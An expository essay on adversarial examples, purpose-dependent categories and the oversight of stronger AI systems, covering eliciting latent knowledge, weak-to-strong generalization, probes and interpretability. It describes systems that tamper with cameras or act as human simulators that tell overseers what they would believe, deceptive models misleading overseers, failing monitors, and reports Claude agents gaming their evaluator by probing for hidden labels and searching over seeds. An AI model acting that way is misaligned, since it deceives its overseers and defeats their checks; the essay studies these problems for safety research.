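An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Buckner describes a network that labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after such a change. Many researchers treated these misclassifications as plain errors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that they happen because networks rely on patterns that people can't see but that do predict the right label.

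They use "feature" for any function *f* that turns an image **x** into a number, whether or not a network has learned it. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if

E[*y* · *f*(**x**)] ≥ *ρ* for some *ρ* > 0

where E is the average over images. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst allowed change **δ** to each image:

E[min *y* · *f*(**x** + **δ**)] ≥ *γ* for some *γ* > 0

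A feature can be useful without being robust. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, say between 0 and 1. Suppose a fixed pattern shifts each number up or down by 0.01 in pictures of cats, and in the opposite direction by the same amount in pictures of dogs. Nobody would see it, but adding up the shifts, counting each as positive if it matches the cat pattern and negative if it doesn't, gives about +31 for cats and −31 for dogs. If the rest of the picture adds independent noise of 0.2 per number, the total varies by only about 11, so its sign identifies the animal correctly more than 99% of the time. An attacker can reverse the pattern by changing each number by 0.02.

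To test whether real images contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network normally on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then altered each training image just enough for that network to put it in the next class on the list, and relabeled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog now had the label "frog". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs.

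The new network classified 43.7% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a normally trained network. A network that had learned only what people can see would have called the dogs frogs and scored close to zero. When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, which made the visible content unhelpful rather than misleading, accuracy rose to 63.3%.

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally human phenomenon", because people decide which changes to an image shouldn't matter. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor ears and tails over an equally predictive pattern of faint specks.

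### Bugs, leaks and shortcuts

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no such patterns. Nakkiran made images that fooled one network while ten others still classified them correctly. These images fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. In a repeat of the mislabelling experiment, training on them gave an accuracy of 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for ordinary adversarial examples. The original experiment gave 43.7%, so the size of the effect depends a lot on how researchers alter the images.

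In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples were useful patterns. Later work supports the view that only some are. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) applied small rotations, crops and colour changes to ordinary adversarial examples and to Nakkiran's. The ordinary ones kept their false label about 95% of the time, while about 86% of Nakkiran's went back to the correct label. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds probably lie on a spectrum.

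Another objection is that the new network learned from the labels rather than the alterations. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A second network trained only on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on normal test images. If the first network tends to call green pictures frogs, the second can learn from those mistakes that green suggests a frog, which is often true.

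Wallace is right that good accuracy doesn't by itself prove that invisible patterns exist. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) traced at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to faint visible cues in an experiment with random labels. But neither reply refutes the main result. In the dog-to-frog version, visible cues point to the wrong class. Nakkiran's labels were also a network's wrong answers, yet the new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the right answers.

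I find the most serious challenge in later work on how widely the patterns are useful.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, made images containing mainly the invisible patterns and trained networks on them in other ways, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with normal images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.307 for the invisible patterns and 0.791 for the visible ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible patterns are shortcuts tied to one training method. The patterns may still be real, but they support few kinds of inference, and on Boyd's account a good category supports many.

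Some of the patterns may come from inside the networks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2025) found that superposition (packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions) is enough to create adversarial examples, though they can also arise in other ways. In their artificial networks, the share of attacks that also fooled a second network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' arrangements of features became more alike. So when one altered image fools several networks, the cause may be a weakness they share rather than a pattern in the world. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and an ordinary image classifier that also point to superposition as one cause.

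*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the invisible patterns are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

### Artefacts that carry information

Buckner argues that some of these patterns are artefacts, which an instrument produces reliably when it interacts with the world. They are not noise, but they would not exist without the network. Unlike the artefacts a sparse autoencoder produces, these would be in the network itself and would help it predict.

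The Doppler effect is Buckner's main comparison. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn plays the same note throughout. If the note has frequency *f*, the train's speed is *v* and the speed of sound is *c*, a person beside the track hears

*f* × *c* / (*c* − *v*) as the train approaches, and *f* × *c* / (*c* + *v*) as it leaves.

With a 400 Hz horn, a train moving at 34 metres per second and sound travelling at 340, the listener hears about 444 Hz and then 364 Hz. Anyone who concluded that the horn had changed its note would be wrong. But someone who understands the effect can work out the train's speed from the two pitches:

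*v* = *c* × (444 − 364) / (444 + 364) ≈ 34 metres per second

Weather forecasters use the same effect to measure how fast something is approaching.

Whether an artefact is harmful can depend on the task. When engineers rebuild a signal with a sudden jump from a limited number of smooth waves, the result overshoots at the jump. Buckner imagines using this method on heartbeat recordings. The overshoot would help someone find the jumps, but it could seriously mislead someone reading the voltage to set a pacemaker.

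Buckner's proposal is plausible, but we can't tell from it which invisible patterns are artefacts. Buckner suggests analysing the same data with many different methods and trusting the patterns that keep appearing. As Buckner admits, this works only if researchers know which parts of the method to vary. Li and colleagues ran roughly this kind of test, and the invisible patterns mostly did badly.

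A pattern that people can't see may still be an ordinary part of the world. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three, so a bird's plumage can have real contrasts that we miss.

### Wrong for the purpose

A network that diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's marker on an X-ray seems to be a counterexample to the idea that different classifications can each be right. The network is wrong, and it would be absurd to defend its use of the marker as just another way to classify X-rays.

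Dupré's view can accommodate this. The marker is an excellent feature for sorting X-rays by hospital but a bad one for diagnosis, because moving a patient to another hospital changes the marker but not the patient's lungs. Once someone has chosen a purpose, the facts determine which features serve it, and most features won't. Doctors can choose whether to group viral and bacterial pneumonia together, but their choice doesn't affect whether a patient has an infection.

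The more worrying version of the objection is that people can choose a purpose to suit the feature. If the goal is only to predict the labels in one dataset, the marker is a good feature. Magnus's *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds* has a chapter on "the menace of triviality", which discusses "cooking up natural kinds". Pluralism is worth little without some protection against this. Researchers can state the purpose before they see the results, and say where the feature has to work. For example, the purpose "diagnose pneumonia at hospitals outside the training data" rules out the marker.

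Some features are also poor choices for almost any purpose. Goh identified a type that mixes a useful, robust pattern with a useless, fragile one, and Buckner compares it with "grue". There is always a more reliable feature that predicts at least as well.

### Who sets the purpose?

If correctness depends on purpose, the same feature can be acceptable for one use but not another. A network that recognises chest drains could help a researcher count treated cases of collapsed lung in old X-rays, even though it is poor at diagnosis. How well people must understand a feature also depends on the use. Gambhir and colleagues ask much more of a claimed discovery than of a model that serves as a fast substitute for a slow physics calculation. They accept a largely opaque model as a substitute, provided it reproduces the results and physicists know where it stops working.

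Engineers set the first purpose when they choose what the network must predict and which labels count as correct, though they may not think of this as a decision about values or categories. Ilyas and colleagues trained their networks for accuracy alone, and by that standard the invisible patterns were fine. They conclude that anyone who wants robust and understandable models has to explicitly build human preferences into training.

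Specialists are usually better placed than engineers to say which distinctions matter in their work, but they don't all want the same thing, and a mistake may harm someone else. A radiologist may want a program that misses as few cancers as possible, while a patient may also want to avoid unnecessary biopsies, and the mammogram doesn't determine how to balance the two.

A group that uses another group's benchmark can also adopt its purpose without noticing. Lindsey and colleagues scored their detectors against experts' prophage labels, which makes sense for finding prophages. But a hospital tracking the spread of antibiotic resistance needs to find other mobile DNA too, and the top-scoring detector might be good at ignoring it.

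## What goes wrong when overseers check a stronger system against their own categories?

An overseer with a clear purpose may still not know whether to trust a system's answer. Suppose an AI program recommends discharging a hospital patient tonight, and the doctors disagree. The recommendation depends on a feature that no doctor can describe, like the CT pattern I87. The doctors could overrule the program when it is right or follow it when it is wrong.

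Which mistake is worse depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the program is right when it disagrees with the doctors, *a* the cost of overruling good advice and *b* the cost of following bad advice. On average, overruling costs *pa* and following costs (1 − *p*)*b*, so the doctors should follow the program only if

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose the program recommends discharging 100 patients whom the doctors would keep, and it is right about 90 of them. Suppose also that an unnecessary night in hospital does 1 unit of harm and sending a sick patient home does 50. Overruling the program every time does 90 units of harm, while following it every time does 10 × 50 = 500. The doctors should therefore overrule the program unless it is right more than 98% of the time. But if the program recommends keeping a patient whom the doctors would discharge, the harms are reversed, and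 they should follow it if it is right more than 2% of the time.

Rejecting any advice that depends on an unfamiliar feature would work well for the first kind of disagreement but terribly for the second. A better rule needs an estimate of *p*, which the doctors can get from past disagreements if they know what happened to the patients. The problem is much harder when the overseer can't find out what happened.

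### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes a camera's current view and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People can't follow the more complicated action sequences, but they can watch the predicted video and judge whether the diamond looks safe. The system searches for actions whose predicted videos people would approve.

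Some of those actions would tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. The search increases this danger because it selects from the plans that people approve. Suppose one plan in 10,000 protects the diamond, while one in 1,000 lets a thief take it but leaves the camera showing the diamond in place. People who judge by the video would be right about 99.9% of all plans, but ten of every eleven plans they approve would lose the diamond.

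To predict the picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the reporter's answers to match what the predictor represents, even when people can't check them.

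"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" contrasts two possible reporters. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents about the diamond into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and answers accordingly.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
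|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief took it and faked the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

### Why human labels can't separate the two reporters

People can label the first two rows correctly, but those labels don't distinguish the two reporters, because both get them right. In the third row, people who don't suspect the camera would supply the wrong label. If the camera fools them on 20 of 1,000 training questions, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 980, so training would favour the simulator. Removing the 20 bad labels would only leave the two tied, with each matching all 980 that remain.

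One remedy is to have a person stage a theft and then label the video, since that person knows something other viewers would miss. Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could pass this test by reasoning like the cleverest possible human viewer, yet still miss a trick based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

AI assistants might teach people such facts, but explanation can be much harder than prediction. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might need far more computation to train than a future version of AlphaFold that only predicts the folds. Human understanding could therefore lag behind the predictions.

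Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, and could eventually become more complicated than the model of human reasoning.

The three authors' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, held a contest for better ideas in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, along with counterexamples to the main families of proposals. In one proposal, a thief raises a screen showing a fake picture, faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two camera frames. At that point a human simulator would abruptly change its answer from "no" to "yes", although almost nothing had changed in the room, so training could penalise abrupt changes. The counterexample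 is a predictor that stores facts as sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence would be a tiny change inside the predictor but a large change in the world it describes, so an honest reporter would also change its answer abruptly.

These counterexamples deliberately assume the worst case. They are good reasons to doubt that any of the methods is guaranteed to work, but they don't show how often training would produce a human simulator.

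Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of the argument into theorems. They call an answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* honest if, for every alternative *ŷ*,

Pr(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | observations)

where the probabilities come from the system's own model of the world. Their first theorem says that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every "robustly capable" system will reproduce the evaluator's judgements. Their second says that even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, a method that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may still produce a simulator, provided that the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere.

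No real network is "robustly capable" in the first theorem's sense, which requires behaving optimally under every possible change in the environment, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. The second theorem shows only that a simulator is possible. Both theorems also assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables.

### Finding "diamond" in an unfamiliar model

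Christiano and colleagues devote much of their report to ontology identification, the problem of locating human concepts inside a model that describes the world with different variables. In an easy case, the predictor records what is at each point in space, and a translator finds the diamond by checking every point.

Even a precise definition may not be enough. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If a system represents only protons, neutrons and electrons, somebody still has to specify which arrangements of them count as carbon atoms and bonds.

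The system's concepts could also be broader than ours. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that forecasts society using principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which people wouldn't recognise the system's internal patterns as concepts. The Evo 2 feature that fires on both prophages and scrambled CRISPR spacers may be a mild example.

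*Core assumptions of ELK* argues that the problem is solvable only if "diamond" is a natural concept for both the human and the predictor, and calls this assumption the main foothold for a solution. The assumption seems right for a missing diamond, which Christiano and colleagues chose because it is a clear case. It is less plausible for a decayed prophage, whose correct label may depend on why someone is asking.

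### Do capable networks learn the same concepts?

Ontology identification would be easier if capable learners tended to arrive at similar concepts. John Wentworth proposed a version of this idea under the name "natural abstractions". In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' internal representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one processes images and another text, because the representations are approaching the same statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

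Some 2025 work pursued this idea, including comparisons between artificial networks and biological vision. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Many similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated networks, and this chance similarity grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of test inputs. Researchers also often report only the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to match well by chance.

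To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which inputs corresponded in the two networks, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffling produced. The trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared, but agreement about neighbours remained. If one network places a picture near certain others, another network tends to do the same, though the distances between neighbours need not match.

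Unrelated networks score low on this measure. If each network lists the *k* nearest neighbours of each of *n* inputs, unrelated networks share on average *k* / (*n* − 1) of those neighbours, whatever the size of the networks. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs, that is 1%. The surviving agreement is therefore good evidence that networks learn some of the same structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the local and global scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

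The result is only mildly encouraging for an overseer, because two networks could represent the same skin spots as similar and still differ in which ones they classify as melanoma.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

While the ELK researchers looked for guarantees, a team at OpenAI tested how well an imperfect supervisor can do in practice. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a small language model stood in for the human and a larger one for the stronger system. The researchers trained the small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained the large model on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

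PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median recovery was about 25%, and rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised it to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. Students also usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, although that task is the closest of the three to real human oversight.

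The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, but larger students copied fewer. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained this way should imitate its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero. The gain therefore depends partly on the student imitating its supervisor imperfectly, which fits Friedl and colleagues' first theorem.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge two reasons why their experiment may be too easy. A future system will probably represent human behaviour well, so it could imitate human errors more easily than a large model imitates a small one's. Their models had also been trained on a lot of human writing about the tasks. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to bring out, because no human text would demonstrate it.

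Later theories mostly explain how the student avoids its teacher's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier work in which the student simply can't fit them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations, such as stopping training early, and studies the number of examples the teacher labels as another factor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a bound that links the gain to disagreement:

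student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − *ε*)

The misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.12 and *ε* is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.20. An overseer can measure the misfit, but *ε* is small only under assumptions that are hard to check without the right answers, such as the assumption that the student can represent those answers. So disagreement can be a sign of improvement, but the overseer can't decide from its size alone whether to trust the student.

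*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students with weak supervisors still generally do worse than models trained on correct labels, and that wrong labels do much more damage when the test data differ from the training data.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat-preference task and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000.

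Both the teacher and the student in that experiment were small models. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' leading methods on a much larger production model, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The agents could also submit as many solutions as they liked and get a score based on a comparison with the correct answers. An overseer without those answers couldn't run the same search.

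### Monitors that depend on human labels

Overseers could monitor a system's activations instead of relying on its answers, for example with a probe for false statements. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result concerns training that depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't rule this out. But if people judge every training example correctly, "true" and "people believe it" get the same labels, and the probe could learn either.

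Even a probe trained without labels can depend on the overseer's judgement. One of the Claude agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.93, included a probe that found a direction in the activations without using labels. The probe separated the answers into two groups but couldn't determine which group was correct, so the method chose the one that agreed more often with the weak teacher. This rule would choose the wrong group where the teacher is wrong more often than right.

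Monitors can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Lee and colleagues describe an SAE feature for refusing harmful requests, identified using chat conversations, that failed to generalise to ordinary web text processed by the same language model. The chess probes held up better on Chess960, but changing the pieces' starting position is a fairly modest test.

If a monitor raises no alarm, the overseer learns little about patterns nobody labelled. A monitor built on Swiss-Prot categories, for example, would miss most of the protein features that Simon and Zou found.

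*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality while telling it how good each one is, then asking it to behave as though its evaluator were ideal. This makes sensible use of the differences between evaluators, but it requires the model to extrapolate beyond the best one in training. The model might learn to give the answer a slightly better human evaluator would accept, which could still be wrong.

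### What the scientists could rely on

Researchers in the scientific cases could often check against an outcome that didn't depend on the disputed category. The Go program lost its stones, and the colorectal cancer patients either survived or died. In the vault case, the people judging the outcome see it through a camera that the system may have tampered with. More sensors would help, but a sufficiently capable system might get around those too.

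The scientists also had more time than the doctors, who must decide the same day whether to send a patient home. Pathologists could follow patients for about eight years, and nobody comes to harm while a protein feature remains unexplained.

The researchers' verdict also had no effect on how the networks in those studies were trained. ESM-2, for example, wasn't rewarded for having features that looked meaningful to biologists. But when a system learns from its overseer's approval, training rewards whatever earns that approval, including answers that are merely convincing.

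The Claude agents readily found ways to exploit their evaluator. Some changed a single uncertain answer and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden label. Others tried many random seeds and kept the highest-scoring result. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked instead of relying on the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, but could recognise them because they knew what the score was supposed to measure. They recommend testing the agents' methods on new datasets.

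### Accepting a proof before understanding it

Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if training rewards only results. But in mathematics, people can safely accept a result that nobody understands yet.

A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, how persuasive the explanation is, or whether the central idea matches anything mathematicians have named. Mathematicians can accept the theorem immediately and spend years trying to understand why it is true.

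People still have to trust the checker and make sure the formal statement means what they intended. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no even prime is greater than 2. The theorem is true but useless, and a similar flaw could be hard to spot in a statement with dozens of definitions.

Mathematicians can at least write their definitions down exactly. To get a comparable proof that the diamond is safe, someone would have to define "the diamond is in the room" in terms of the predictor's own model and have evidence that the model was accurate.

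## How can overseers learn or test concepts they do not have?

An overseer who can't get a proof could try to learn the system's concepts, or at least test them from outside. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this but have tried them mostly on concepts people already had.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words for machine concepts. You could manage without the word "house" by describing one every time, but you couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse" from the description. They also doubt that larger models will come to share our concepts, since a system that outperforms people will probably have more concepts people lack.

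The researchers tried this on Gemma, a Google language model. A language model turns each word it reads into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They added a new word and trained only its embedding, leaving the rest of Gemma unchanged. They wanted the word to mean "good by Gemma's own standard". To teach it this meaning, they had Gemma score several of its answers to each question, then trained the embedding to favour the highest-scoring answers over the lowest. When asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave answers that averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. The word had evidently captured something, but the difference is small. The researchers learned from it that Gemma often gives refusals low scores, though they could also have learned this by reading the low-scoring answers.

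A larger experiment by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts, using 2,100 examples for each. On 100 new questions, they measured how far each word moved Gemma from its ordinary behaviour towards the training examples:

share of gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of the examples − ordinary score)

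Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for "single-sentence answer" averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, which implies answers of about two sentences.

The researchers then asked Gemma what the words meant, although it had never seen them defined. They checked each of Gemma's descriptions by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring the gap again.

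| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did well, but a stronger model, Gemini, wrote them by summarising Gemma's replies to twelve questions about each word. Gemini may sometimes have described how Gemma was behaving instead of what Gemma said about the word. A description can also pass this test without being a good explanation. The one for wrong answers scored 127%, yet much of it consists of instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters. Those instructions would produce wrong answers, but they would give a person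 a poor idea of the concept.

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the single-sentence word, its oddest suggestion was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. An overseer given this word as an explanation would know that it shortens both models' answers, but not why.

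Other experiments found similar gaps. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) reports that the model occasionally explained a new word with other words it had made up. In *Concept Tokens* (2026), researchers trained a word for a fictional tower in Montevideo. The model learned the general theme, but its predictions for the tower's location varied between Montevideo and Buenos Aires.

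In nearly all of these tests, the researchers had chosen the concept and knew what a correct description would be. The closest to an unfamiliar concept was "an answer that Gemini finds more probable than a reference answer". Gemma produced such an answer 67% of the time with a trained word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. That result measures control over the model, but not whether a person learned what makes an answer probable. The method also requires a model that can answer questions, so nobody could use it to ask ESM-2 about a protein feature.

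### Asking the model to teach

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a longer conversation in which the model tutors the user. The model would work out what the user knows and adapt its explanations, so that the user gradually builds an accurate picture of the model. In a hypothetical example, a talking chess program notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then sets puzzles that lead the player towards a new concept, and answers the player's questions. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had no such tutoring.

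Kim and colleagues suggest testing the student on new examples. If researchers can query a function *f* that gives the machine's output for each input, they compare the student's predictions with that output. If they can't, they could check whether the lessons help the student with a practical task, such as winning chess games. Either test would need a comparison group that spent as long talking to the model about something else.

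A student could get a perfect score on the first test and still learn something false, because the test measures only whether the student has learned the model's concept. For example, someone who had mastered KataGo's concept of a living group would misjudge rings of stones exactly as KataGo does.

The main objection to this approach is that it relies on the model to cooperate. A deceptive model would be ideally placed to mislead its overseers, because it would have information about what they understand and control over what they are told. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be unsuitable for such a model, and recommend inspecting a model's internals directly where the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two methods by questioning a model while researchers alter its activations, so that any false answers would have to stay consistent with what the researchers could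 see. This might catch some lies, but they have not tested it.

Even a cooperative model may be unable to explain its own behavior correctly. Kim and colleagues compare such a model to native speakers, who use grammar fluently but struggle to explain its rules. Tests for lying would not catch an explanation that was sincere but mistaken.

### Looking for consistency instead of human labels

An overseer who doesn't trust the model's explanations could look for what it represents as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do this without any human labels. They took yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They then trained a probe on the activations to give each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for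 "No", by minimising

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

averaged over the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

On average across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When the researchers filled the prompt with wrong answers, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 80%. However, the method does not determine which of its two groups is "true", and for their evaluations the researchers chose whichever labelling was more accurate.

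*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that properties other than truth can pass this test. A probe can track any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the letter *k*. If it outputs *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, both terms are zero for every question, which is a perfect score.

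The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also tested whether training would find them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and looked for probes that would tell positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes mostly tracked whether Alice called the review positive.

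The Alice result is more worrying for an overseer. Alice's beliefs are as consistent as true ones, so adding more rules of logic wouldn't exclude them. A probe could therefore track what people would believe about the diamond, as the human simulator does.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had more success with a later method, which searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from the rest of the set. One task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The method was right about 80% of the time, as good as training on the correct labels, while people were right about 60% of the time. The bloggers' own records of their gender provided an independent check. This is evidence that overseers can get answers from a model that they couldn't have supplied themselves.

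But the method finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, as they had expected.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested several methods under harder conditions and found none reliable. Most methods sorted political statements by political leaning instead of by whether they were factually correct. The methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, and when some questions had no factual answer. Overseers should expect all of these conditions in practice. For example, most computer code is not malicious, and the most prominent difference between two sets of X-rays may be which hospital took them.

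### Using SAEs to find what nobody specified

All the consistency methods start with a question. Overseers could use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find patterns that nobody thought to ask about. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better suited to this than to acting on known concepts. They cite a study of 113 classification tasks in which classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained on the original activations. In another study, asking a language model to include a concept worked better than boosting the matching SAE feature. Such results led a Google DeepMind team to give SAEs a lower priority.

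SAEs did better when researchers studied what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on the headlines' embeddings, picked features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and people rated them as more helpful.

The best part of this approach is that errors in the SAE don't have to spoil the result. Once a feature has a description, such as "expresses surprise", people or another model can label the headlines without using the feature and check whether surprising ones get more clicks.

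That check requires a description of the concept. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it in advance as the answer, even if it is familiar once revealed, as surprise is. The CT pattern I87 still has no description, so nobody can label new scans for it by hand.

*Glyph* shows that features are much easier to describe when people have already put the underlying information into words. Among its disease-predicting features, 88.6% of those from written radiology reports passed the interpretability test, compared with about half of those from the scans. SAEs can therefore give overseers a useful list of candidate concepts, but the least familiar ones will be the hardest to check.

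### Studying a model without deploying it

An older proposal, microscope AI, would have people learn from a model but never let it make decisions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes how engineers would train a model to predict some data, using interpretability tools to verify that it isn't pursuing goals of its own. They would then study what it has learned and use that knowledge to make decisions themselves. The researcher Chris Olah compares studying such a network to looking through a telescope, which teaches us something about the telescope but much more about the stars. The Italian pathologists came close to microscope AI when they scored the cancer pattern TAF without using a network.

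*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls the problem of verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanisms largely unsolved, even when its weights are public. Researchers can practise on an easier version, the auditing game described in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. One person secretly alters a network, and another has to find the change using only interpretability tools. For example, the altered network might label any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. Success would show that the tools can catch that kind of change, but a network could still contain other mechanisms that they miss.

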